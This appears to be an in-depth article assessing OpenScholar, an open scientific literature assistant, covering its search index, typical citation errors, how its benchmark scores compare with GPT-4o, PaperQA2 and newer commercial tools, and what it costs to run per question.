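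The index can also stay on disk, but searches are then slower. A simple exact search compares the question with every passage, so it reads the whole index. A fast solid-state drive reading 5 GB a second would take 72 seconds to get through 360 GB. If the feedback notes lead to three more searches, reading alone could take almost five minutes in total. A server with the whole index in memory could do each search in a second or two.

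Heavy compression is the cheapest solution. In *RAG Retriever*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, a user describes a Wikipedia index with 21 million passages and 768 numbers for each. The text and full embeddings take up 79 GB on disk, but the compressed index is only about 3 GB. At the same rate, OpenScholar's index would be about 33 GB, small enough for a well-equipped desktop computer. However, compression makes the distances between passages less accurate, and the reranker cannot recover a passage that the first search missed. Asai and colleagues do not compare index formats, so a team that compresses the index should test it on questions whose important papers it already knows.

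The text of the passages also needs disk space, because the embeddings only help to find a passage and the language model still has to read it. One of the 136 compressed text files in Hugging Face's *peS2o* is 732 MB. If the others are similar, the download is about 100 GB, and it will be several times larger once unpacked. A terabyte should be enough for both the text and a two-byte index.

Few groups need all 45 million papers. At the average of five passages per paper, an index of one million papers that uses two bytes per embedding value would take about 8 GB, or around 30 GB if every paper had full text. A single department could store an index of this size and include subscription papers it has the right to process.

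### What failures look like to a user

OpenScholar's mistakes are usually hard to spot because its answers are fluent and most of its links lead to real papers. A user has to know the field or open the sources to notice them.

Answers sometimes omit an important paper. Asai describes one about robot planning that left out the paper that first identified a particular bottleneck. Later papers often explain an idea in words close to a user's question, so their passages can probably outrank the original. An expert in photonics noticed that OS-GPT4o had cited theoretical papers when describing experimental techniques for cooling tiny levitated particles. The expert still preferred the answer because it had more detail, but someone using it to write a literature review would have credited the wrong people.

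The system can also cite outdated papers. When a user asked about large foundation models in robotics, it cited a paper on a model with 307 million parameters, although RT-2, with 55 billion, already existed. OS-GPT4o made a similar mistake with a question about recent experiments on the Casimir force, a tiny attraction between surfaces in a vacuum. Several of the papers it cited dated from 2006, 2009 and 2012, while the human expert chose work from 2017, 2019 and 2021. The judge gave OS-GPT4o top marks for coverage but complained that the experiments were too old for the question. Including the word "recent" in a question does not filter papers by date, and citation counts favor older work. Asai and colleagues suggest using publication dates in the ranking. Until then, users should check the years in the reference list and search separately for new work.

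The hardest failure to spot is a citation to a real paper that does not support the sentence it is attached to. One question was about how auto-regressive language models, which read text in one direction, compare with bi-directional ones at finding passages. OS-8B's answer used ERNIE-Search as an example of an auto-regressive model, but ERNIE is bi-directional. It also quoted precise results on a "Natural News dataset", probably a garbled version of Natural Questions, a standard test in this field. The same answer gave the score for bi-directional models as 0.0167, then 0.0131, then 0.0156. The judge still gave it five out of five for organisation, relevance and coverage.

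On the questions with expert-written answers, only 42.5% of OS-8B's citations passed an automatic check for whether the cited source supported the sentence. The check was probably too strict, since only 44.4% of the experts' own citations passed. It tested each sentence alone, even when the next sentence carried the relevant citation.

A biomedical question shows how much a bad citation can matter. The question was whether microcapsules can cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. OS-GPT4o answered that alginate capsules of 100 to 200 micrometres can, citing a paper on capsules for delivering gene products to the rodent brain. The smallest blood vessels in the brain are less than 10 micrometres wide, so capsules this large could not reach the barrier through the blood. The cited research most likely concerns capsules implanted directly in the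 brain. The judge preferred this answer to the human one because it listed more kinds of microcapsule that could supposedly cross.

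## Judging the quality claims against commercial models

The judge's preference for the microcapsule answer counted as a win for OpenScholar. The claim that OpenScholar matches or beats commercial models rests on wins like this, its correctness scores and its citation accuracy. All three mainly show an advantage over the May 2024 version of GPT-4o without a search tool. They are a poor guide to how OpenScholar compares with newer commercial assistants, most of which beat OS-8B by about 20 points or more in Ai2's own 2025 test.

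### How ScholarQABench scores an answer

ScholarQABench combines seven sets of questions. Asai and colleagues took three from earlier work: true-or-false claims in biomedicine, yes-or-no medical questions, and detailed questions about machine learning papers. Each question in these three sets can be answered from a single paper. For the other four sets, scientists who had or were studying for a PhD wrote questions that require several papers to answer. Their instructions gave the example of how chronic inflammation contributes to colon cancer.

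Only the 100 computer science questions test whether a long answer drawn from several papers is correct. Experts searched the literature for about 40 minutes per question, without AI tools, and listed the points a good answer should contain. They then read answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Perplexity Pro and an unpublished prototype, and could revise their lists. This may have slightly favoured GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro, since the experts could add points from their answers. The final lists average 4.4 points per question.

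An OpenAI model marks each answer against the list. General criteria (length, expertise, citations and excerpts from sources) make up 40% of the score, and the experts' points make up 60%. Each point earns between 0 and 1, and must-have points count twice as much as nice-to-have ones:

score = 100 × [0.4 × G + 0.6 × (2M + N) / (2m + n)]

G is the mark for the general criteria, from 0 to 1. M and N are the total marks for must-have and nice-to-have points, and m and n are the numbers of those points on the list. For example, if a list has two of each, an answer that covers both must-haves and one nice-to-have, and gets half marks on the general criteria, scores 70.

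"Correctness" is a misleading name for this score because the general criteria give credit for excerpts. Many researchers want excerpts, but an answer can be correct without them. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that a system without citations or excerpts tends to score low even when it does well on everything else. They don't say how the 40% is divided among the four criteria. If the shares are equal, missing excerpts alone could lower a score by 10 points, which is more than OS-8B's lead over GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered without retrieval, so it had no retrieved text to quote.

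The experts' lists also depend on judgement. For ten questions, two experts wrote separate lists, and the team compared four AI services' scores under each list. The correlation was 0.79 for the full score but only about 0.6 for the experts' points alone. Many lists also include background or a discussion of challenges that the question did not strictly require. Language models write this easily, which gives them an advantage over a system that simply answers the question.

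Citation scoring needs no expert answer, so it works on every set. A smaller language model, trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim, goes through the answer sentence by sentence. Recall is the share of sentences needing a source whose citations support them. Precision is the share of citations that support their sentence and are not redundant. Citation F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

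A system therefore cannot score well by citing one safe paper or by attaching ten papers to every sentence.

### The lead over GPT-4o and PaperQA2

According to Nature Asia's press release for the journal article, OpenScholar beat GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2 by 5.5% in correctness. These are differences in points on a 0 to 100 scale, and the relative leads are about 14% and 12%. The preprint's abstract gave 5% and 7%, but the differences between the scores in its results table match the press release exactly, so the journal version seems to have corrected the headline figures without changing the underlying scores.

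| System | Correctness, computer science | Citation F1, computer science | Citation F1, mixed fields | Citation F1, biomedicine | Citation F1, neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 45.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity Pro | 40.0 | – | – | – | – |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the datastore | 46.7 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o with the datastore | 52.4 | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
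| OS-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| OS-70B | 52.5 | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| OS-GPT4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |

GPT-4o's result with OpenScholar's datastore of papers changes the comparison most. Given the best passages from the datastore, but no feedback loop or citation check, GPT-4o scored 52.4, slightly above OS-8B. Its deficit in the headline comparison therefore came from the lack of retrieved passages. With the datastore, even a standard Llama 3.1 8B with no training for the task outscored GPT-4o without it.

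The preprint gives no margins of error. In Ai2's later test, which also had 100 computer science questions, the margin for OS-8B was ±2.6 points. If the margins here are similar, the 1.3-point difference between OS-8B and GPT-4o with the datastore is too small to show which is better, but OS-8B's 6.1-point lead over GPT-4o without it is probably real.

On all four sets, OS-8B's citation F1 is 11 to 35 points higher than GPT-4o's with the same datastore. This is a substantial achievement for a model that runs on one graphics card, and better citations matter more for a literature review than a point or two of correctness.

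PaperQA2 is a much closer rival on citations. It beats OS-8B on the mixed and biomedical questions, ties on computer science (48.0 against 47.9) and falls just behind on neuroscience. The team had to run it without its developers' private collection of papers, so the original may do better. They used PDFs suggested by OpenScholar's search and Semantic Scholar instead. PaperQA2's answers are also much shorter, averaging 167 words and three citations on the mixed questions, compared with 579 words and 22 citations for OS-8B. Someone who wants a few dependable references might prefer it, although short answers miss more of the points on the experts' lists.

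OS-70B runs the same pipeline with Meta's larger Llama 3.1 70B. It beats OS-8B on citations in three of the four sets and has the best citation score on two of them. It is worth considering for an institution that wants open weights and can afford several graphics cards. However, the team did not include it in the human evaluation. OS-GPT4o has the highest correctness score, but its citations score lower than OS-8B's on every set except biomedicine, where it leads by less than a point.

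OpenScholar's lead is less consistent on simple questions. GPT-4o without retrieval judged 77.8% of the true-or-false biomedical claims correctly, compared with 76.0% for OS-8B with retrieval. On the yes-or-no medical questions, OS-8B scored 76.4% and GPT-4o scored 65.8%.

Perplexity Pro's low score is the hardest to interpret. The scoring rewards excerpts, and the team could not collect the passages behind Perplexity Pro's citations, so some of the missing points may reflect what its website displayed. An automatic rating of organisation, coverage and relevance on the mixed questions gave it 4.15 out of 5, about the same as OS-8B's 4.12, but that rating agreed only weakly with human judges.

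### How often GPT-4o invents a citation

Nature Asia repeats the preprint's statement that GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations. The preprint's own table gives a wider range.

| Model | Invented citations, computer science | Invented citations, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| OS-8B | 0% | 0% |

In biomedicine, GPT-4o's answers cited an average of 5.24 papers, of which 4.97 did not exist. The upper figure for nonexistent citations should therefore be about 95% rather than 90%, and nothing in the table explains the difference.

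These rates are for models working from memory. Asai and colleagues asked each model to answer the question and list the titles of the papers it had used, then checked whether the titles existed. Their questions were narrow, whereas Niimi asked for papers on general computer science topics and found that GPT-4.1 invented 19% of its references. Neither test measured how often ChatGPT invents references in ordinary use.

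OS-8B scored zero for invented references mostly because it is designed to cite passages retrieved from real papers. GPT-4o should also come close to zero when it has to cite passages from the same datastore, though the preprint does not report that figure. The table is good evidence for using a search tool, but not for the claim that open systems invent fewer references than commercial ones.

GPT-4o's citation F1 was close to zero on every set, partly because it invented papers and partly because of how its citations were checked. When a paper it cited did exist, the team checked the claim against the abstract, because GPT-4o had supplied no passage. They checked OpenScholar's claims against the passages it had retrieved, often from the body of a paper. An abstract leaves out most of a paper's details, so some of GPT-4o's real citations may have failed unfairly. So few of its citations were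 real, though, that a fairer check would hardly have changed the ranking.

### What "on par with human experts" means for citations

The claim that OpenScholar cites as accurately as experts comes from the 108 mixed questions, for which scientists wrote full answers. The team ran the same automatic check on the scientists' citations and each system's citations.

| Author of the answer | Average words | Average citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
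|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 290 | 6.0 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| OS-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| OS-GPT4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 37.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 42.2 | 47.2 |

OS-8B and the experts score 0.1 points apart. OS-GPT4o scores about five points lower, so the claim of parity holds only for the small open model. PaperQA2, one of the systems OpenScholar is said to outperform, scores higher than the experts.

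Similar scores on this check are only weak evidence that OS-8B's citations are as good as the experts'. The check failed more than half of the experts' citations, even though they had to copy out the paragraph that supported each claim, and a check this strict can hide real differences. Suppose it passes 46% of good citations and 10% of bad ones. Then the experts' precision of 44.4 would mean that about 96% of their citations were good, and OS-8B's 42.5 would mean about 90%. OS-8B would have more than twice the share of bad citations despite scoring only two points lower. The check's true error rates are unknown, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why having people read a sample of the citations would give much more convincing evidence.

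At the measured rates, about twelve citations in an OS-8B answer fail the check, compared with about three in an expert's answer. The proportion that fails is the same, but OS-8B answers contain more citations, so a reader who intends to verify every reference has far more work to do.

### Which answers the experts preferred

For the human evaluation, 16 experts compared the scientists' answers to the 108 questions with answers from GPT-4o, OS-8B and OS-GPT4o. Twelve of the experts had also written answers, but nobody judged responses to their own questions. One to three experts reviewed each pair, spending about five minutes on it, and chose the better answer or declared a tie.

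| System | Preferred to the human answer | Tie | Human answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OS-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OS-GPT4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

GPT-4o won only 32% of the time alone, but 70% with OpenScholar's search and feedback steps (OS-GPT4o). That gain shows how much those steps improve a proprietary model, not what an open one can do. OS-8B won 51% of its comparisons, which is somewhat better than even because the experts called another 12% ties. Excluding ties, it won 58%.

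Even that lead may be due to chance, because there were only 108 questions. If each question counts once, the margin of error on the difference between OS-8B's wins and losses is about 17 points, and the difference is only 14. OS-GPT4o's lead of 47 points is far too large to be due to chance. OS-8B's answers therefore seem to have been about as popular as the experts', while OS-GPT4o's were clearly more popular.

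The experts agreed reasonably well, with an agreement score of 0.68, or 0.70 under a looser treatment of ties. They also rated each answer on its own. OS-8B averaged 0.7 points out of 5 higher than the human answers on coverage, but scored lower on organisation and relevance. OS-GPT4o scored higher than the human answers on both coverage and organisation.

Experts rated about 84% of the human answers useful when they appeared beside GPT-4o's, but only 63% beside OS-8B's and 58% beside OS-GPT4o's. They may have become harder to please after seeing a fuller answer, or different experts may have had different standards. In either case, the similar ratings for OS-8B (72% useful) and GPT-4o (70%) are weak evidence that the two are equally useful, and the direct comparisons are more reliable.

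OpenScholar's answers may have won because they were longer. OS-8B's were twice as long as the experts' answers, and OS-GPT4o's were about two and a half times as long. To test this, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten OS-GPT4o's answers to 50 of the questions. The shortened versions averaged 333 words, still 15% longer than the human answers. Experts preferred the shortened versions or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length ones, so length explains little of OS-GPT4o's success. The team did not repeat the test with OS-8B, whose lead was small enough that length could account for all of it.

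Each human answer was a paid task that took about an hour. The writers could use ordinary search engines but no AI tools, so their answers were not the best that experts can produce. A published review, or an answer from someone who already knew the topic well, would be a much harder test.

An expert's preference for an answer also doesn't mean that the answer is accurate. Asai and colleagues read 59 of the experts' explanations for their preferences and found that 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations. They acknowledge that the experts may have paid more attention to the overall quality of the writing than to facts and sources, and an expert could hardly have opened 22 references in five minutes.

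### Newer commercial tools score much higher

The GPT-4o in these tests was 21 months old when *Nature* published the paper. That May, Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, introduced OpenScholar as outperforming GPT-4o, which was then two years old. Critics can fairly object that nobody choosing an assistant in 2026 is deciding between OpenScholar and a GPT-4o without search.

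The researchers' use of GPT-4o is reasonable, since they had to fix their comparisons at some point and peer review took more than a year. The model's age also hardly matters for testing whether a small model with a good collection of papers to search can beat a much larger one without retrieval. But a library that wants to replace a subscription needs to know how OpenScholar compares with the product it is paying for.

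The best evidence on these quality claims comes from Ai2. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) tested OS-8B alongside commercial assistants on ScholarQA-CS2, a successor to the computer science part of ScholarQABench. Its 100 questions come from users of OpenScholar's public demo. The score is the average of four measures: citation recall, citation precision, the share of paragraphs that address the question, and coverage of the important points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the answers.

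| System | Score | Margin of error | Papers searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 85.5 | ±1.6 | Its own index |
| SciSpace Deep Review | 84.6 | ±1.3 | Its own index |
| FutureHouse Crow | 81.1 | ±1.7 | Its own index |
| GPT-5 in a simple search loop | 79.8 | ±3.5 | Ai2's collection |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.4 | ±1.4 | The web |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 67.3 | ±1.2 | The web |
| OS-8B | 58.0 | ±2.6 | Ai2's collection |
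| You.com Research | 55.0 | ±2.2 | The web |
| GPT-4o in a simple search loop | 53.3 | ±3.4 | Ai2's collection |

OS-8B still beat GPT-4o by 4.7 points when GPT-4o could search, which supports the original finding. But OpenAI Deep Research beat OS-8B by 21 points, and Elicit beat it by 27. OS-8B's main remaining advantage in this comparison is that it was by far the cheapest of these systems to run.

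Access to paywalled papers cannot explain the whole gap, because the GPT-5 agent scored 22 points higher than OS-8B when both searched Ai2's collection. That collection is a hosted service, so OS-8B's score may differ from what a user would get with the downloaded datastore.

The age of the language model is also only part of the explanation. In the same simple loop, the newer GPT-5 mini scored 26.7, but Ai2's later Scholar QA system scored 78.5 with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. How a system searches, organises its evidence and attaches quotations evidently matters a great deal, and Ai2 had improved on OpenScholar's methods by the time of Scholar QA.

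ScholarQA-CS2 also has biases, since Ai2 built both the test and several of the systems that do best on it. The marking scheme takes its list of important points from the answers of the systems being tested. Bragg and colleagues measured the effect of this by leaving out one system at a time. Three of the five systems they tried, including Elicit and Ai2's own, lost an average of 2.5 points on coverage, while OpenAI's and Perplexity's lost less than one. These losses are too small to explain a 20-point gap.

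Elicit's score deserves more caution. Experts consistently ranked its answers lower than the automatic marking did. The experts' ranking of systems correlated moderately with the automatic one when Elicit was included (0.47) and much more strongly when it was excluded (0.80).

The citation rules probably put general chatbots at a disadvantage. A citation earns full credit only if the answer includes a supporting quotation, and half credit if the paper's title suggests that it fits. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) note in *DR Tulu* that commercial systems typically give only a link. The rules may therefore have reduced OpenAI Deep Research's lead over OS-8B, which was still 21 points.

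Shao and colleagues report scores on the same test of 69.8 for Gemini 3 Pro with search and 74.8 for GPT-5 with OpenAI's search. Their own open model, which has 8 billion parameters like OS-8B, scored 88.3, so a small open model need not score lower than commercial ones. Part of its lead may come from its training on questions from OpenScholar's users, the same source as the test questions.

Results for "OpenScholar" in other studies do not always come from OS-8B. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that write up related research, ran the pipeline with Meta's Llama 4 Scout instead. Its result helps judge OpenScholar's search and feedback steps, but it does not measure the performance of OS-8B, the model most users would download.

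None of the ScholarQA-CS2 scores measures how often a system invents references. The scoring checks whether the quoted text supports the claim, but not whether the paper exists or contains the quotation. Bragg and colleagues partly addressed this by discarding quotations from systems that had no access to real literature.

Rao and colleagues found in 2025 that 3.5% of the links given by OpenAI's deep research agent and 13.3% of those given by Google's were probably invented. For commercial tools that search, these rates are a much better guide than GPT-4o's 79% to 95%, although they cover web addresses of all kinds, not just scientific papers. In February 2026, Ai2 wrote that general-purpose AI systems "often cite irrelevant work or invent sources outright". This fairly describes a model answering from memory, but "often" overstates how frequently OpenAI's research tool invents sources.

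Citations to real papers that do not support the claim are likely to remain a problem for longer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a newer open model that scored 91.5 out of 100 for citation precision on the automatic check in ScholarQA-CS2. It lost the other 8.5 points for citations that lacked either support or a quotation. This score is not comparable with OS-8B's 42.5, which came from an older, stricter check. Even at 91.5, an answer with 20 citations would probably include one or two that a careful reader should not rely on.

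## Working out the cost per question

In Ai2's 2025 test, OS-8B scored well below the newer commercial assistants but was by far the cheapest to run, so price is now one of the best reasons to choose it. Asai and colleagues put that price at 0.3 cents per question. This is a fair estimate of the computing needed to write an answer, but it leaves out the search index and assumes a shared hosting service that does not offer OS-8B. A university that rents machines for the whole system would pay roughly $1,000 a month or more, regardless of how many questions its researchers ask.

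### Where the published prices come from

The preprint gives a price for each system on the computer science questions.

| System | Price per question | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OS-8B | $0.003 | A hosting company's rates for open models |
| OS-70B | $0.01 | The same company's rates |
| OS-GPT4o | $0.05 | Probably OpenAI's fees for GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o from memory | $0.006 | Probably OpenAI's fees for GPT-4o |
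| PaperQA2 | $0.30 to $2.30 | GPT-4o fees, which rise with the number of PDFs |
| Perplexity Pro | $0.002 | A $20 subscription divided by 9,000 questions |

The team ran the open models on its own machines and estimated their cost from the prices of Together AI, which hosts open models and charges by the token. LLM Reference's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Together AI* lists a rate of $0.18 per million tokens for OS-8B's base model. At that rate, the published price of 0.3 cents per question pays for about 16,700 tokens. Ten passages come to about 3,300 tokens and a typical answer to about 800, so drafting, criticising, revising once and checking the citations would take around 18,000. The published price is therefore plausible for a question that needs one revision. Three revisions would bring the cost to about half a cent.

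The price for plain Llama 3.1 8B with the datastore looks too low. Asai and colleagues give $0.0001, the same as for Llama without any retrieved text, but processing ten passages alone would cost about $0.0006. At the listed price, OS-8B costs 30 times as much as this simpler setup, but the true ratio is probably closer to four.

The journal version may have changed the OS-8B price. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports from the *Nature* paper that a review costs either 1 cent or 5 cents. These match the preprint's prices for OS-70B and OS-GPT4o, so the reporter may have used the 70B figure, or the journal may have raised or rounded up the OS-8B price. The article's "less than a penny" fits either price, because it converts 1 cent to 0.7p. The calculations below use $0.003 for OS-8B. If the right figure is $0.01, OS-8B costs about three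 times as much but is still cheap.

Asai and colleagues call both OS-8B and OS-GPT4o "orders of magnitude cheaper than PaperQA2". That is true of OS-8B, which is 100 to 770 times cheaper, but too strong for OS-GPT4o, the version experts rated highest, which is only 6 to 46 times cheaper.

Perplexity Pro's price per question is the least comparable because it depends on how much a subscriber uses the service. A subscriber would have to ask 300 questions every day to pay only 0.2 cents for each. Someone who asks 100 questions a month pays 20 cents for each, about 67 times the price of OS-8B. The daily limit has also changed. ArnoldIT's *AI Research Tool from Perplexity Is Priced to Undercut the Competition* (2025) quotes a VentureBeat report that $20 bought 500 deep research queries a day, which would lower the minimum price to 0.13 cents.

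### A department's monthly bill

At the preprint's prices, a department would pay the following amounts each month.

| System | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-8B | $0.30 | $3 | $30 |
| OS-70B | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| OS-GPT4o | $5 | $50 | $500 |
| GPT-4o from memory | $0.60 | $6 | $60 |
| PaperQA2 | $30 to $230 | $300 to $2,300 | $3,000 to $23,000 |
| Perplexity Pro | $20 | $20 | $40 |

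One Perplexity subscription becomes cheaper than OS-8B at about 6,700 questions a month, since $20 divided by $0.003 is 6,667. After 9,000 questions the department needs a second subscription, which makes OS-8B cheaper again until about 13,300. A single subscription becomes cheaper than OS-70B at 2,000 questions a month and cheaper than OS-GPT4o at 400.

Each researcher would normally need a separate subscription, so twenty researchers would pay $400 a month. OS-8B would cost less than that unless they asked more than 133,000 questions a month. Based on these prices alone, OS-8B would be the obvious choice for almost any department.

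### Costs missing from the published price

The department could not buy OS-8B at 0.3 cents a question, because Together AI's per-token rate was for the standard Llama model, which many customers share. OS-8B is a modified model, and Together AI directs customers with custom models to dedicated machines rented by the minute (*On-demand dedicated endpoints*, 2025). The company no longer lists a per-token price for the standard model either. The listed model closest in size is Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, at $0.17 per million tokens read and $0.25 per million written (*Available models*).

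The price also seems to leave out the cost of the You.com web searches used to produce the published scores. The cloud company DigitalOcean charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, according to its *Inference Pricing*. If You.com charges about the same, one search costs a cent, more than three times the published price of the whole answer. If the feedback notes led to three more searches, the search fees alone would be 4 cents.

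Reranking is cheaper, but its cost grows with the number of passages. DigitalOcean charges $0.01 per million tokens for a reranker from the same family as the one OpenScholar's team started from. At that price, scoring 100 passages would cost about 0.03 cents and scoring 1,000 about 0.3 cents, as much as writing the answer. A group that rents its own graphics card can run the reranker on it at no extra charge.

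Adding new papers costs more in labour than in computing. The downloadable datastore stops at October 2024, so a group that wants later papers has to collect them, clean the text and compute the embeddings. At DigitalOcean's rate of $0.02 per million tokens for a comparable embedding model, embedding a million papers would cost about $33 at five passages each, or $133 if all of them had full text. Recomputing the embeddings for all 234 million passages would cost about $1,600. But someone still has to find the papers, check that the university is allowed to process them, and test the new index.

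### Renting a complete setup

The biggest missing cost is for machines that have to stay on between questions. Hugging Face's *Pricing* lists Nvidia's L4, a 24 GB graphics card large enough for all of OpenScholar's models, at $0.80 an hour, or $584 for a 730-hour month. Hugging Face's ordinary servers cost about 1.7 cents per gigabyte of memory per hour, and the index needs about 33 GB of memory if heavily compressed or 360 GB at two bytes per number.

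| Monthly cost | Compressed index | Two-byte index |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | $584 | $584 |
| Memory for the index | $404 | $4,402 |
| Total | $988 | $4,986 |
| Per question at 100 a month | $9.88 | $49.86 |
| Per question at 1,000 a month | $0.99 | $4.99 |
| Per question at 10,000 a month | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The total for the two-byte index is probably too high, because it estimates the price of a very large server from the prices of small ones, and cloud companies often charge less per gigabyte for machines with a lot of memory. The compressed index is the more sensible choice for most groups anyway. *DS SERVE*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that searches 400 billion words with less than 200 GB of memory. OpenScholar's passages contain at most 59 billion words, so at the same ratio they would need about 29 GB of memory. Disk space for the text would add perhaps $100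 a month to either total.

Self-hosting costs the same as 50 subscriptions at $20 a month each with the compressed index, or 250 with the two-byte index. It can therefore save money for a university library that would otherwise buy subscriptions for a few hundred people, but not for a single research group. These figures exclude staff time. If an engineer who costs $50 an hour spends two weeks setting up the system and a day a month maintaining it, the average monthly cost in the first year rises by about $730, and the compressed setup has to replace about 86 subscriptions to break even.

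Almost no one could match the published price. To bring the cost of the graphics card alone down to 0.3 cents a question, the card would have to answer 195,000 questions a month, or more than four a minute, day and night. Together AI made a similar calculation for the standard Llama 3.1 8B in March 2025. It found that two of Nvidia's much faster H100 cards became cheaper than paying by the token only above 622,222 tokens a minute, or about 37 OpenScholar questions a minute.

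A group can save most of the money by turning the machines off when they're idle. Hugging Face bills by the minute, and Together AI's *Pricing* confirms that the company doesn't charge for stopped deployments. At the 0.9 minutes per question that Asai and colleagues measured, the compressed setup would finish a batch of 1,000 questions in 15 hours and cost about $20. An L4 is slower than the cards most AI laboratories use. If it took three minutes per question, the batch would cost nearly $70, or 7 cents per question. Batches therefore suit a systematic search with a long list of questions, but not a researcher who wants an answer immediately.

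Rental prices can also rise. Together AI charged $3.36 an hour for an H100 in March 2025 and now charges $5.49, or about $3,950 for a month of continuous use. OS-8B doesn't need such a powerful card, but anyone planning to run a service for several years should allow for price increases. A university that already owns a suitable server is much better off because it pays mainly for electricity and staff.

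### Is it a fraction of the price of GPT-5 with deep research?

On the *Nature* podcast, Price quotes Hajishirzi's claim that OpenScholar costs a fraction of what GPT-5 with deep research does. The quote comes from *Nature*'s news story, which gives no figures for it. The claim is true if it refers to the computing cost of one more answer, but it can be false for a group that has to rent the machines.

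OpenAI's models are also available through an API, a service that takes requests from programs and charges by the token, so the cost of a deep research report can be estimated. Runs vary a lot in length, so the estimates below assume that the model reads 200,000 tokens, writes 20,000 (including its hidden reasoning) and makes 30 web searches. The prices are DigitalOcean's for December 2026, which the company says match the developers' own.

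| Model | Reading | Writing | Searches | Total per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.75 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.90 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.60 | $0.80 | $0.30 | $2.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.60 | $0.80 | No charge | $2.40 |

On these assumptions, a GPT-5 report costs 250 times as much as an OS-8B answer at the published price, and 15 times as much as an OS-GPT4o answer. The assumptions would have to be very wrong for the GPT-5 report to be cheaper than either. If GPT-5 read only 20,000 tokens, wrote 5,000 and searched five times, the report would still cost about 13 cents. Longer runs can cost several dollars, although providers give large discounts when a model rereads the same text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the discount cuts the price of reading from $8 to $0.40 per million tokens.

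At 1,000 questions a month, self-hosting the compressed setup costs 99 cents per question, more than the estimated cost of a GPT-5 report. It becomes cheaper at about 1,300 questions a month, or 2,300 with staff time included. With the two-byte index, self-hosting becomes cheaper only after about 6,600. Hajishirzi's claim therefore holds for a busy shared service but not for a small group that keeps a rented copy running all month.

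Deep research services sold through an API fall in the same price range. PromptCost, a price-comparison site, listed OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research in May 2026 at $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, so the same report would cost about 86 cents. VibeCodeHQ's *Perplexity Sonar Pricing 2026* gives separate rates for the sources, reasoning and searches in Perplexity's version, which add up to roughly 65 cents for a similar run. The page also gives a price of "$5 per research report", which doesn't fit those rates and may have been confused with the $5 fee per 1,000 searches.

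Most researchers use a subscription instead. CostBench's *Perplexity API vs OpenAI Pricing (2026)* listed OpenAI plans at $8, $20 and $100 per user per month in May 2026. On the $20 plan, ten deep research reports a month cost $2 each, and fifty cost 40 cents each, if the plan's limit allows that many. Someone who already pays for ChatGPT to write code or edit text pays nothing extra for the reports, so OpenScholar saves them money only if it replaces the whole subscription.

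Prices for commercial models can rise or fall. GPT-5 now costs far less per token than OpenAI's best model, and DigitalOcean lists GPT-6.2 Astra at a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra. But the software developer Simon Willison noted that Google had scheduled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon to double on 1 December 2026. A cost comparison made in February, when Hajishirzi's remark appeared, could give quite different results by the end of the year.

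The researcher's own time usually costs more than any of these tools. Asai and colleagues paid $35 to $40 to the experts who wrote answers. They give the amount "per person", but it is probably an hourly rate, because each expert wrote nine answers on average, at almost an hour each. At $36 an hour, a minute of the researcher's time costs 60 cents, 200 times as much as an OS-8B answer. A 75-cent GPT-5 report covers its cost if it saves the researcher 75 seconds.

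An OS-8B answer has about 22 citations, and opening each for a minute would take $13 worth of the reader's time. Checking PaperQA2's three would take less than $2 worth, so its answer would be cheaper overall even at the top price of $2.30. The comparison is a little unfair to OS-8B, because its longer answers cover more and a reader may not check every citation. Still, saving 75 cents a question is not a good reason to choose OS-8B over a more accurate assistant.

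### Who pays for the free demo

The public demo was free to use because Ai2 covered the cost. By February 2026, more than 30,000 people had asked it nearly 90,000 questions, according to Times Higher Education. That is about three questions each, so many visitors probably tried it once and left. At published prices, the model's share of the cost for all these questions would have been $270 with OS-8B or $4,500 with OS-GPT4o.

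Keeping the service available probably cost much more. If Ai2 had rented the compressed setup for the fourteen and a half months between the launch and the *Nature* paper, it would have spent about $14,000, or 16 cents per question. The two-byte index would have raised the total to $72,000. These estimates are rough because the demo searched a different index and Ai2 may pay less for its machines. Either amount is small for a large research institute, but an individual scientist could hardly afford to offer such a service for free.

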